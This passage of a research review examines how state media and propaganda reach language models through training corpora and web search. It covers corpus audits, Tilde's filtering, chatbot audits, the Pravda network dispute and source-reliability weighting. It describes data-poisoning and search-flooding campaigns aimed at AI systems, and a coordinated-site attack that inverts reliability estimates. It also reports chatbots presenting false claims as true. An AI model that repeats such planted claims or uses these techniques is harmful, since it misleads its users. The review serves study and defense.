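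Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the rise somewhat, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. More seriously, the audit leaves out privately owned news. Li and colleagues note that state media's share of news pages would be more informative than its share of all pages, but they didn't calculate it. If private newspapers have also blocked crawlers, controlled state media could make up a growing part of the news that remains.

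It is also uncertain how far this affects the leading commercial models, because their developers can pay for access to a broadcaster's archive or use older crawls from before the publishers opted out. Li and colleagues audited the text available in the corpus but didn't train any models on it, so they didn't measure what a model would learn from it. Blocking may also affect chatbots that search the web live, if it keeps an outlet's pages out of their results.

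### Languages with little else to read

In some smaller languages, state media supply a substantial part of everything in the corpus.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Of which from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
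| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In Uyghur, controlled outlets account for about one page in ten (17.8% × 58.5%). A high share of state media, as in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. A public broadcaster may be one of the few organisations that regularly publish good text in a small language. Filtering out all state media would make models worse at Māori without making them less biased.

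Russian and Chinese look much safer by this measure, with state media at 1.0% and 0.2% of pages. But Li and colleagues identified pages by web address, so they could not count state text that had spread to other sites. Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself and matched 1.64% of Chinese documents. That is about eight times the share Li and colleagues found, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the corpora and definitions of state media differ. Only 12.2% of the matches were on known government and news sites. Counting only those would have given 0.2% of documents, almost the same figure as Li and colleagues' audit. Developers who check only web addresses could therefore miss most of the official wording in their Chinese training data.

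### Where trust in an outlet comes from

Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models describe governments. They did not ask the models whether Xinhua is more trustworthy than Reuters, so their results don't explain why a model prefers one outlet's name to another's.

Khan and colleagues tested whether models prefer the outlets whose names appear most often near words about good journalism. The companies' training data isn't public, so the researchers searched ten well-known public corpora instead. For each outlet, they counted the documents containing both its name and the phrase "journalistic standards", then compared the counts with the models' rankings.

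The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This is not very surprising, because a document that accuses an outlet of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it for upholding them. The result rules out a simple effect of frequency but leaves open Yang and Menczer's hypothesis that models condense what people have written about each outlet. Testing that hypothesis would require classifying each mention as praise or criticism and searching for many more phrases, since few people who call a newspaper unreliable mention "journalistic standards".

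There is better evidence that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users, changes source preferences. Khan and colleagues tested two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. Because both models started with the same parameters, any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards.

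The table gives the standard deviation of the outlets' scores in percentage points, where about 29 again means one fixed ranking.

| Test | Meta's version | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking American outlets directly | 28.4 | 21.3 |
| Choosing between articles labelled with American outlets | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Ranking American, European and Chinese outlets directly | 28.7 | 7.2 |
| Choosing between articles labelled with those outlets | 14.6 | 0.6 |

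DeepSeek's version showed almost no preference between articles, but it still ranked the American outlets fairly firmly when asked. It probably kept much of the base model's information about their reputations but stopped using it to choose articles. Its direct ranking of the international outlets was also weak, so its information about those outlets may have become harder to retrieve.

One pair of models can't show which part of post-training made the difference, or whether companies could use it to correct a bad ranking without weakening a good one. Khan and colleagues contrast their result with that of Itzhak and colleagues, who found that other cognitive biases mostly form during initial training. The two findings could both be true if models learn sources' reputations during initial training and post-training determines how much those reputations count.

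A fairly cheap experiment could test whether learning to trust an outlet is separate from absorbing its claims. Researchers could invent two newspapers and train copies of a small model. One copy would read articles that praise the first newspaper's accuracy but contain none of its reporting. Another would read that newspaper's reports with its name removed. If the two effects are distinct, the first copy should prefer new articles under the newspaper's name, and the second should repeat its claims but show no such preference. A quicker test could use the Llama copies that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news. Researchers could show them the same article under Xinhua's name and under Reuters's, and see whether they have come to favour Xinhua.

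### Filtering Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep state propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters, the first of which removed blacklisted websites in every language, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers.

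The researchers still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, as one would expect if official wording spreads well beyond official sites. So they applied a second filter to the Russian text alone. They used software to sort the documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

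Bergmanis and colleagues justify treating Russian text differently by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and Russia also restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these subjects will therefore tend to repeat the government's view, whatever Russians privately think. They argue that text in the corpus's other languages comes from countries where people can disagree in public.

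The second filter selects documents by subject, not viewpoint. An exiled journalist's investigation of the war uses many of the same words as a state television script, so the filter would probably delete both. It could also remove ordinary history. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost some cultural and social detail from places such as Russian forums. Comparing documents with known state articles, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese, would be more precise but would miss propaganda in new wording.

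Nobody has measured whether the filtering worked. That would require training a second model on the unfiltered text, which Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford at this scale. They also haven't tested TildeOpen for political bias, and they warn that it may still reproduce Russian propaganda. A smaller test of the filtering should be affordable, since Waight and colleagues chose a version of Llama 2 that fits on a single processor. Tilde could train one copy of such a model on the filtered Russian text and another on the unfiltered text, then ask both, in Russian and in Latvian, about the war.

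## Which sources do deployed chatbots and search agents rely on?

A state outlet's claims can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training or through a web search. In 2026, four organisations published audits of chatbots or the models behind them, with headline failure rates ranging from 16.6% to 71%. These rates can't be meaningfully averaged or ranked because each organisation asked a different kind of question and counted something different as a failure.

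### Four audits and what they counted

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) describes a study of chatbots' citations by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, FDD put about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. Some questions were neutral and others favoured one side.

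*GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examines one Russian influence operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and collected about 3,000 answers from five models in English, French and German, or roughly four answers for each combination of claim, model and language.

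Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and The Insider summarises the results in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The last audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), came from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the disinformation risk of news sites. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly covered by mainstream outlets.

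| Audit and month of publication | What the prompts asked about | Search | Counted in the headline figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siskind (FDD), March | Three conflicts, always ending "Cite your sources" | On | Citing a state-aligned outlet | 57% of responses |
| Miller and colleagues (Demos), July | The sanctioned group's own claims | Answers contained links, but memory and search were not separated | Repeating a claim uncritically or endorsing it | 16.6% of responses |
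| RSF, September | News from sanctioned outlets | On | Supplying the news | Three chatbots complied, two did so after repeated requests, one refused |
| GDI, October | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | On | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) |

The researchers chose the questions in all four audits, so the figures in the table don't show how often an ordinary user meets state propaganda. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports an analysis that counted at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites through chatbot links in the last quarter of 2025, a small fraction of those sites' traffic. This count leaves out people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking on its links.

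The wording of a question can more than double how often Russian state-attributed sources appear in chatbots' responses. *Talking Points*, an October 2025 report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of 300 responses. The figure was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost 25% for questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

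### Citing, repeating and endorsing

A chatbot can cite RT to debunk its claim, or repeat the claim without citing any source. This difference matters a lot in one case, where GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported the village's capture, which GDI says never happened.

In one answer, Mistral simply said yes and credited the Russian Ministry of Defence. Claude also repeated the ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Sputnik or TASS quoting the ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude's answer is close to what a careful analyst would write, because it told the reader that the two outlets' reports had a single origin.

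GDI also recorded how the models presented the claims they repeated. Multiplying those figures by the headline rates gives each kind of answer as a share of all answers.

| Share of all answers | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

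The two models look the same in the first row but very different in the others. Even so, Claude presented a contested or false claim as true in about one in five answers.

These percentages are less precise than they would be if each model had answered 128 different questions. GDI asked the Volnoye question eight times, and Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact. If GDI repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and two or three unusual questions could change the result noticeably.

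GDI also found that Claude's citations did not reliably show what it had read. Claude searched in two ways, and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers. Claude read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral did but drew its answers from fewer of them. An audit that counts links, as FDD's did, can therefore miss sources that influenced an answer and include ones that did not.

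Demos's 16.6% includes both responses that endorsed the group's claims and responses that treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an example of endorsement, the more serious kind. Asked about allegations that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to army warehouses and shops, GPT-4.1 mini cited one of the group's articles as supporting evidence. Another 30.9% of responses discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Repeating a source's lies and leaving out its legal status are different faults, so it would be misleading to add the first two figures into a failure rate of 47.5%.

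RSF's test has the least to do with trust, because RSF wanted to know whether chatbots help enforce sanctions on Russian state-run outlets. A chatbot that summarises RT at a user's request has not chosen RT over another source, and a historian of propaganda might make the same request. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all complied with such requests, supplying links and verbatim excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that chatbots sometimes did so after reading pages that stated the sanctions.

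The choice of test can reverse a comparison between companies. Claude handled false claims better than Mistral Large in GDI's audit, but in RSF's audit Claude complied at once, while Mistral's chatbot Vibe resisted at first. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models came top and Mistral's were in the bottom third when the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions. The result is consistent with GDI's. A Claude model marked the answers, which could have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts validated its marking.

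### What the auditors want and how companies replied

All four organisations want action on the problem they measured. FDD, which is hawkish toward governments it regards as US adversaries, asks AI companies to give state-controlled media less prominence. It also wants the US government to demand that its suppliers be transparent about citations. Demos wants Britain to treat the reliability of AI systems' sources as a security matter. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and start infringement proceedings against other companies. GDI, which has long supplied exclusion lists to the advertising industry, proposes them as a partial remedy.

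Interests like these are a reason to check an audit's definitions, where the auditor has the most freedom, but they don't make its measurements wrong. *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical flyingpenguin blog post about the Demos report, also objects to the report's funding. It identifies the funder as Will Perrin, who helped design Britain's Online Safety Act, and criticises the report for recommending wider regulation.

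The companies mostly replied that the auditors had tested the wrong thing. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a model that had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said Demos had tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant, which has built-in reasoning and context scanning. These are fair objections to treating Demos's figures as error rates for the public chatbots, but they don't show that those chatbots do better. Neither company offered Nilsson-Julien figures of its own.

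A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company works to disrupt foreign influence operations and that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That policy risks presenting an invented perspective alongside the others, which Demos counted as a failure. xAI and Google had not responded when the article appeared.

OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them. According to Odessa Journal, an OpenAI representative told ISD in 2025 that part of the problem came from internet search results rather than direct manipulation of the model.

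### How paywalls can favour state media

Search results can be full of state media for reasons unrelated to trust. Many newspapers put their articles behind a paywall or ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated programs may visit. Siskind cites a survey by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching pages to answer questions as well as for training. State outlets seldom block crawlers or charge readers.

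Suppose that ten articles answer a question equally well, eight from newspapers and two from state media. If 71% of the newspaper articles are unavailable, an average of 2.3 remain, and the state share of what the chatbot can read rises to

2 ÷ (2 + 2.3) ≈ 46%

from 20%. A chatbot that picked among the remaining articles at random would cite state media more than twice as often as before, without having any opinion of the outlets. The same blocking has also removed much independent journalism from public training text, as Li and colleagues found.

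Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, was the third most cited source in FDD's audit, after Wikipedia and Congress.gov. Access could explain much of this, since Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles and allows the main search crawlers. Siskind also credits its success at generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of designing content so that AI systems will find and cite it. FDD's evidence doesn't support the GEO explanation, because a large free archive would collect citations without any special design. Comparing Al Jazeera with equally large and open archives would show whether it is cited more than they are, which GEO might then explain.

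Another of Siskind's comparisons has a similar gap. When FDD asked Claude for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, Claude cited the Pravda network, although a Google search with the same words found no Pravda page in the first 100 results. But Siskind notes elsewhere that Claude searches with Brave, so the difference may come from the search engines, with Claude using the results it received.

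The 57% also depends heavily on classifying Al Jazeera as state-aligned. FDD's regional experts, who labelled each outlet by hand, chose that label because the Qatari government provides most of Al Jazeera's funding, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts its press. They left out the BBC because it is editorially independent. The classification is defensible, but the memo also describes the results as propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries, and Qatar and Turkey, home of another frequently cited outlet, are US allies.

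Siskind reports that the models cited Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time". If this figure and the 57% cover the same responses, only 5% of responses cited a state-aligned outlet without citing Al Jazeera. But the denominators are unclear. Three models answering 180 questions would give 540 responses. 52% of those is 281, which is more than the 228 Al Jazeera citations that FDD counted. The percentages may instead describe questions for which at least one model cited the outlet, which would make them higher than the rate for a single chatbot.

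FDD found that chatbots cited Pravda or TASS in response to 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, which didn't ask for a Russian view. Siskind also observes that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited, so the citations alone don't show what the chatbots said.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. It has no connection with the Soviet newspaper of that name. Few people seem to read the sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

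In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based news network, had repeated the false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Retrieved data means what a search returns, but Meduza's headline refers to training data, and the idea that Russia had "groomed" the models themselves spread widely.

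A company can quickly block a site from its search results, but removing information from a model's parameters may require retraining the model.

NewsGuard had earlier given a less dramatic explanation. In October 2024, its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, wrote in the commentary *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news the models can reach. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes an experiment in which the company's own data eliminated such false claims.

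The main challenge to the grooming theory is *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. It criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and counting as failures some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, 152 of 570 answers contained a false narrative and another 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Counting the answers with disclaimers raises the rate from 26.7% to 31.8%.

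In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. They gave each chatbot every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find little else. Three of the prompts concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the 320 answers to the other ten prompts. Five of those prompts were NewsGuard's, and the researchers wrote the other five to match obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia.

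That is good evidence about when Pravda appears, although the comparison group has only three well-known claims. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. But a campaign that floods the web would succeed first where it has the least competition, so we would expect the same pattern with or without deliberate seeding. A propagandist can also create a topic with no competing coverage by inventing an event, such as the capture of Volnoye, which reputable outlets won't have covered because it never happened.

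The citations also don't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim, so the other 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda citation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. Gemini's false answers may have come from its training data, from pages it did not cite, or from false premises in the questions.

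### Did Pravda reach the models through training?

The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 probably got the Pravda network's stories from search results rather than training data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, searched the Common Crawl archive for the network's English-language site and found only 37 archived articles in November 2024, shortly before the tests (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Training is still a possible source, because companies also run their own crawlers and a model could have learned the same stories from RT or the other outlets that Pravda copies.

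This may be different for newer models, because the archive held about 40,000 Pravda articles by November 2025. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but its evidence doesn't support that much certainty. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained before most of the Pravda pages existed, on older Russian material. The model completed an RT article about American laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Developers also filter what they collect, so a model may never be trained on a page in the archive.

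### Observations that would separate the explanations

People on both sides have tended to cite the percentage of bad answers a model gives with search switched on. That percentage can't show whether the bad answers came from the model's training or from the pages it had just retrieved. flyingpenguin fairly criticizes the Demos report on this point.

| Change to the test | If the model learned the claim in training | If the claim came from search in a data void |
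|---|---|---|
| Turn search off | The false claim remains | It mostly disappears |
| Compare models trained before and after the claim first appeared, with search off | Only the later ones repeat it | Neither repeats it, beyond guesses |
| Add a reliable article on the topic to the search results | The claim may persist | The answer improves |
| Give the opening of a Pravda article to a model without chatbot training | It completes the distinctive wording | It writes something else |

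A campaign aimed at search engines would produce the results in the last column too, so these tests can't show whether the network's efforts made any difference. To find out, researchers need to know what a chatbot would have answered without the network. They could save the search results for a question, delete the Pravda pages but keep the RT and Telegram originals, and have the model answer again. If it still repeats the false claim, Pravda added little on that question. They could also compare chatbots' answers on Pravda's topics with their answers on equally obscure topics that no government has targeted. If chatbots repeat unreliable pages as often on the untargeted topics, the shortage of good information is enough to explain the errors.

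Documents are better evidence of whether the operators meant to influence chatbots than the chatbots' answers are. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked plans for a Russian programme called "Project 2026", a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks intended to shape what AI systems will "know" about the war. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports on an Israeli-funded institute that published more than 100 articles in under a month, apparently written for chatbots. Such plans are strong evidence of intent, but they don't show that the plans worked.

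Technical details of a website can be poor evidence of intent. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, says that 98% of the pages Demos audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and treats this as a sign that the operation had configured them for machines. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting, and that Demos's own website has it. The Euronews article on RSF's test has it too. If ordinary sites are about as likely as propaganda sites to use a setting, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and finding it on nearly every page is almost no evidence of why someone built the site.

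Miller also observed that the models cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, on a group of sites that reinforced one another. This is the more telling observation, because an honest publisher has less reason to make one source look like many. Researchers would still need to separate the sites that the operation controls from those that copied its stories unprompted.

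## What makes models weigh sources better?

Researchers have tried several ways to improve how models use sources, but they measure success differently. Some count correct answers, some ask readers which answer they prefer, and others check whether propaganda sites still appear in the search results. A method can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another.

There is also no agreement on which sources a model should trust. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking suits every context, partly because special interests can capture institutions. For example, a regulator with close ties to an oil company may be a less reliable source on a refinery accident than a worker at the refinery. The argument for deferring to outlets with good track records is that a chatbot can't investigate the accident itself. When two reports make claims without support, the outlets' records may be the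 best evidence available. A model that ignored those records would give a site registered last week the same weight as an established news agency.

These views conflict less if the record is specific enough. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed AI-written answers for Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public information service about the European Union. They objected to eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61% of the public considers politically independent. Some were off topic, but every one they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes separately from its news. A single score for Vísir would be too low for its reporting or too high for its opinion pages.

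### Estimating a source's record

Checking thousands of old reports by hand is expensive. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate each source's reliability by comparing it with the others:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Have a model answer a set of test questions from each source's documents separately. For each question, treat the answer with the most weight behind it as correct.
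3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match, ignoring questions on which it has nothing relevant.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

The formula for the weights is

weight = N × reliability − 1

where N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. To answer a new question, the system works down from the most reliable source until it finds four with something relevant, then adds up the weights behind each answer. With 1,000 sources, this shortcut cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

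Probability theory gives a standard for judging such weights. If sources err independently on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, the natural log of its odds of being right. One that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so three of them together get 1.22. If the three contradict the first, the model should still favor the first, which has a 73% chance of being right when the prior odds are even. It would take six of the weaker sources to outweigh it.

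With N set to 2 for a yes-or-no question, Hwang and colleagues' formula also favors the 90% source over the three 60% sources, by 0.8 to 0.6. With N set to 4, the number of sources, the three 60% sources would win by 4.2 to 2.6. That would be wrong here, but it can be right for open questions. If there are nine equally likely wrong answers, independent sources will rarely give the same one, so three 60% sources that agree outweigh the 90% source by about 30 to 1.

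Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine artificial sources. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Bad sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | Estimated weights | Weights from true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
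| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimated weights did about as well as perfect knowledge of the sources, even when seven of the nine were bad.

In a smaller test, the model used Google News to check real claims by two politicians and posts from an account on X. The method rated the politicians 17.5% and 53.9% reliable, close to the 16.5% and 60.6% implied by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It rated the X account 66.0% reliable, compared with 73.8% in the researchers' own checks. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, so none of the politicians' figures describes everything they say.

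### When the sources copy each other

The method could find two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so the bad sources rarely agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues did not test coordinated sources, which do agree.

Suppose one operator runs three sites that always give the same answer. On ten yes-or-no test questions, the sites are right four times and wrong six times, while two newspapers are right every time. In the first round, the sites outvote the newspapers three to two on all six disputed questions. The sites therefore score 100% and the newspapers 40%, the reverse of their true reliability. Later rounds give the same result.

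This is worse than not estimating reliability. With N set to 2, each of the operator's sites now has a weight of 1, and each newspaper has a weight of −0.2. If only one of the three sites covers the next story, the two newspapers would outvote it under equal weighting, but the estimated weights favor the site.

Researchers had described this copying problem by 2009, according to *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024). It could also affect *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer method that estimates a document's credibility from its agreement with other documents. CrEst performs well when many documents are unreliable, but a coordinated campaign would produce the agreement that the method treats as a sign of credibility.

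Merging copied reports before the vote would help, although reworded copies can escape detection. It is safer to score sources on events whose outcome later became clear from evidence that none of them controls. The scores still need regular updates because, as Hwang and colleagues warn, a hacked account could spread falsehoods while it still had a good score.

### Telling the model how far to trust each document

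A reliability estimate is useful only if it affects the model's answer. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models at the time made little use of credibility labels in the prompt, so they trained models to follow the labels. They labelled documents as high, medium or low in credibility, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used these labels to justify the correct answers. The models then learned from about 15,000 examples to produce such explanations.

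One test used multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every genuine one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

Much of the gain may have come from extra practice at answering questions. A copy of Llama 2 7B trained on similar data without labels reached 38.3% when the test prompts included labels. Learning to use labels therefore accounts for perhaps six of the 23 points Llama 2 7B gained from training.

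The training labels reflected only how relevant a document was to the question, but the models later followed labels that also reflected source reliability. Those labels were accurate about the sources because the researchers knew which articles were fake. The test shows that a model can learn to follow labels, but it might follow wrong ones just as readily.

Some newer models may not need this training. GPT-6 Sol already followed the track records that Zhang and colleagues supplied, but other recent models did not.

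### Writing a background check first

A label such as "low" doesn't explain what is wrong with an outlet. Schlichtkrull had GPT-3.5 search the web and write a short background check on each outlet, including its owners, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. GPT-4 then answered questions on disputed subjects using a single web page, both with and without the check. Eleven researchers compared the answers. They preferred the one written with the check in 165 pairs and the one without it in 26, and rated the two equally good in 29.

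Readers were much more evenly split on which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, choosing the one with the check 69 times and the other 56 times. The test also measured readers' preferences, not whether the answers were correct.

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured correctness in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They collected 611 fact-checked claims for which Google returned pages on both sides, and tried using information from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) at three stages. The score is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, out of 100. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 486 of the claims were false, so a system that called every claim false would be right 79.5% of the time.

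| Use of MBFC's information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from low-rated outlets | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Move better-rated outlets up the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show the model each outlet's background | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Of the methods that used information about the outlets, showing the background worked best, but the gain was only about two points. Llama scored slightly higher (68.5) when asked to reason step by step without that information. Ranking by credibility made results worse, probably because the most credible outlet often doesn't have the most relevant evidence. Ge and colleagues add that removing a misleading page can also remove the claim the model needs to examine.

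Ranking by credibility did better in Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed trust value for its type of source, and the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But they used only 120 health documents, and the system could recognise weak sources from their labels. They also measured the quality of the search results, while Ge and colleagues measured the final answers.

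The quality of a background check depends on the information behind it. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) had eight models write background checks on 200 outlets. Every model recovered less than 30% of the facts in reports by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), although the documents supplied included pages that those reports cited. Imperfect scoring explains little of the shortfall, since MBFC's reports scored 84% against themselves in an earlier test by Schlichtkrull. GPT-5 mini, the newest model tested, made fewer errors than the others but recovered no more facts.

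The checks were weakest for local newspapers. Nichols and colleagues read a sample of checks that included 34 local outlets, 71% of which scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. Mistral 7B, for instance, noted that *The Jackson Sun* had no public record of failed fact-checks, which is weak evidence in its favour if few people have fact-checked the paper. Schlichtkrull points out that a background check relies on sources that may also need checking, so at some point the reader has to trust a source without checking it.

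### Reporting the disagreement

A model can avoid relying on one contested ranking by presenting each account with its source. Shaier and colleagues (2024), cited by Schuster and colleagues, taught models to cite sources for every possible answer. This resembles good practice in journalism, such as the International Fact-Checking Network's requirement that members disclose a source's interests if those could affect the evidence it provides.

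Source names alone may not help the reader much. When Ge and colleagues' annotators rated misleading sources that MBFC considers unreliable, they called 69.8% of them trustworthy. A better answer about the refinery would say that a wire service reports a shutdown and quotes two firefighters, that an anonymous channel denies it without giving evidence, and that a shutdown is more likely. It should also say if several reports trace back to one source, as Claude did about the capture of Volnoye.

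A chatbot can create false balance by presenting an invented event as one side of a dispute, which helps the propagandist who invented it. An answer can also cite only sound sources and still leave out one side. Einarsson and colleagues therefore recommend scoring an answer's balance separately from the quality of its sources. They also favour showing readers where information comes from, but have not yet tested whether this changes what readers trust.

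### Blocking sites

The most direct remedy is to keep bad sites out of the search results. GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites attributed to hostile states, and tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, so the test showed no sign that the list improved the answers, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

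Such a list might fail because other sites may repeat the same claim, or the model may have learned it in training. Alyukov and colleagues attribute most citations of the Pravda network to a lack of credible coverage, and a list does not add any such coverage.

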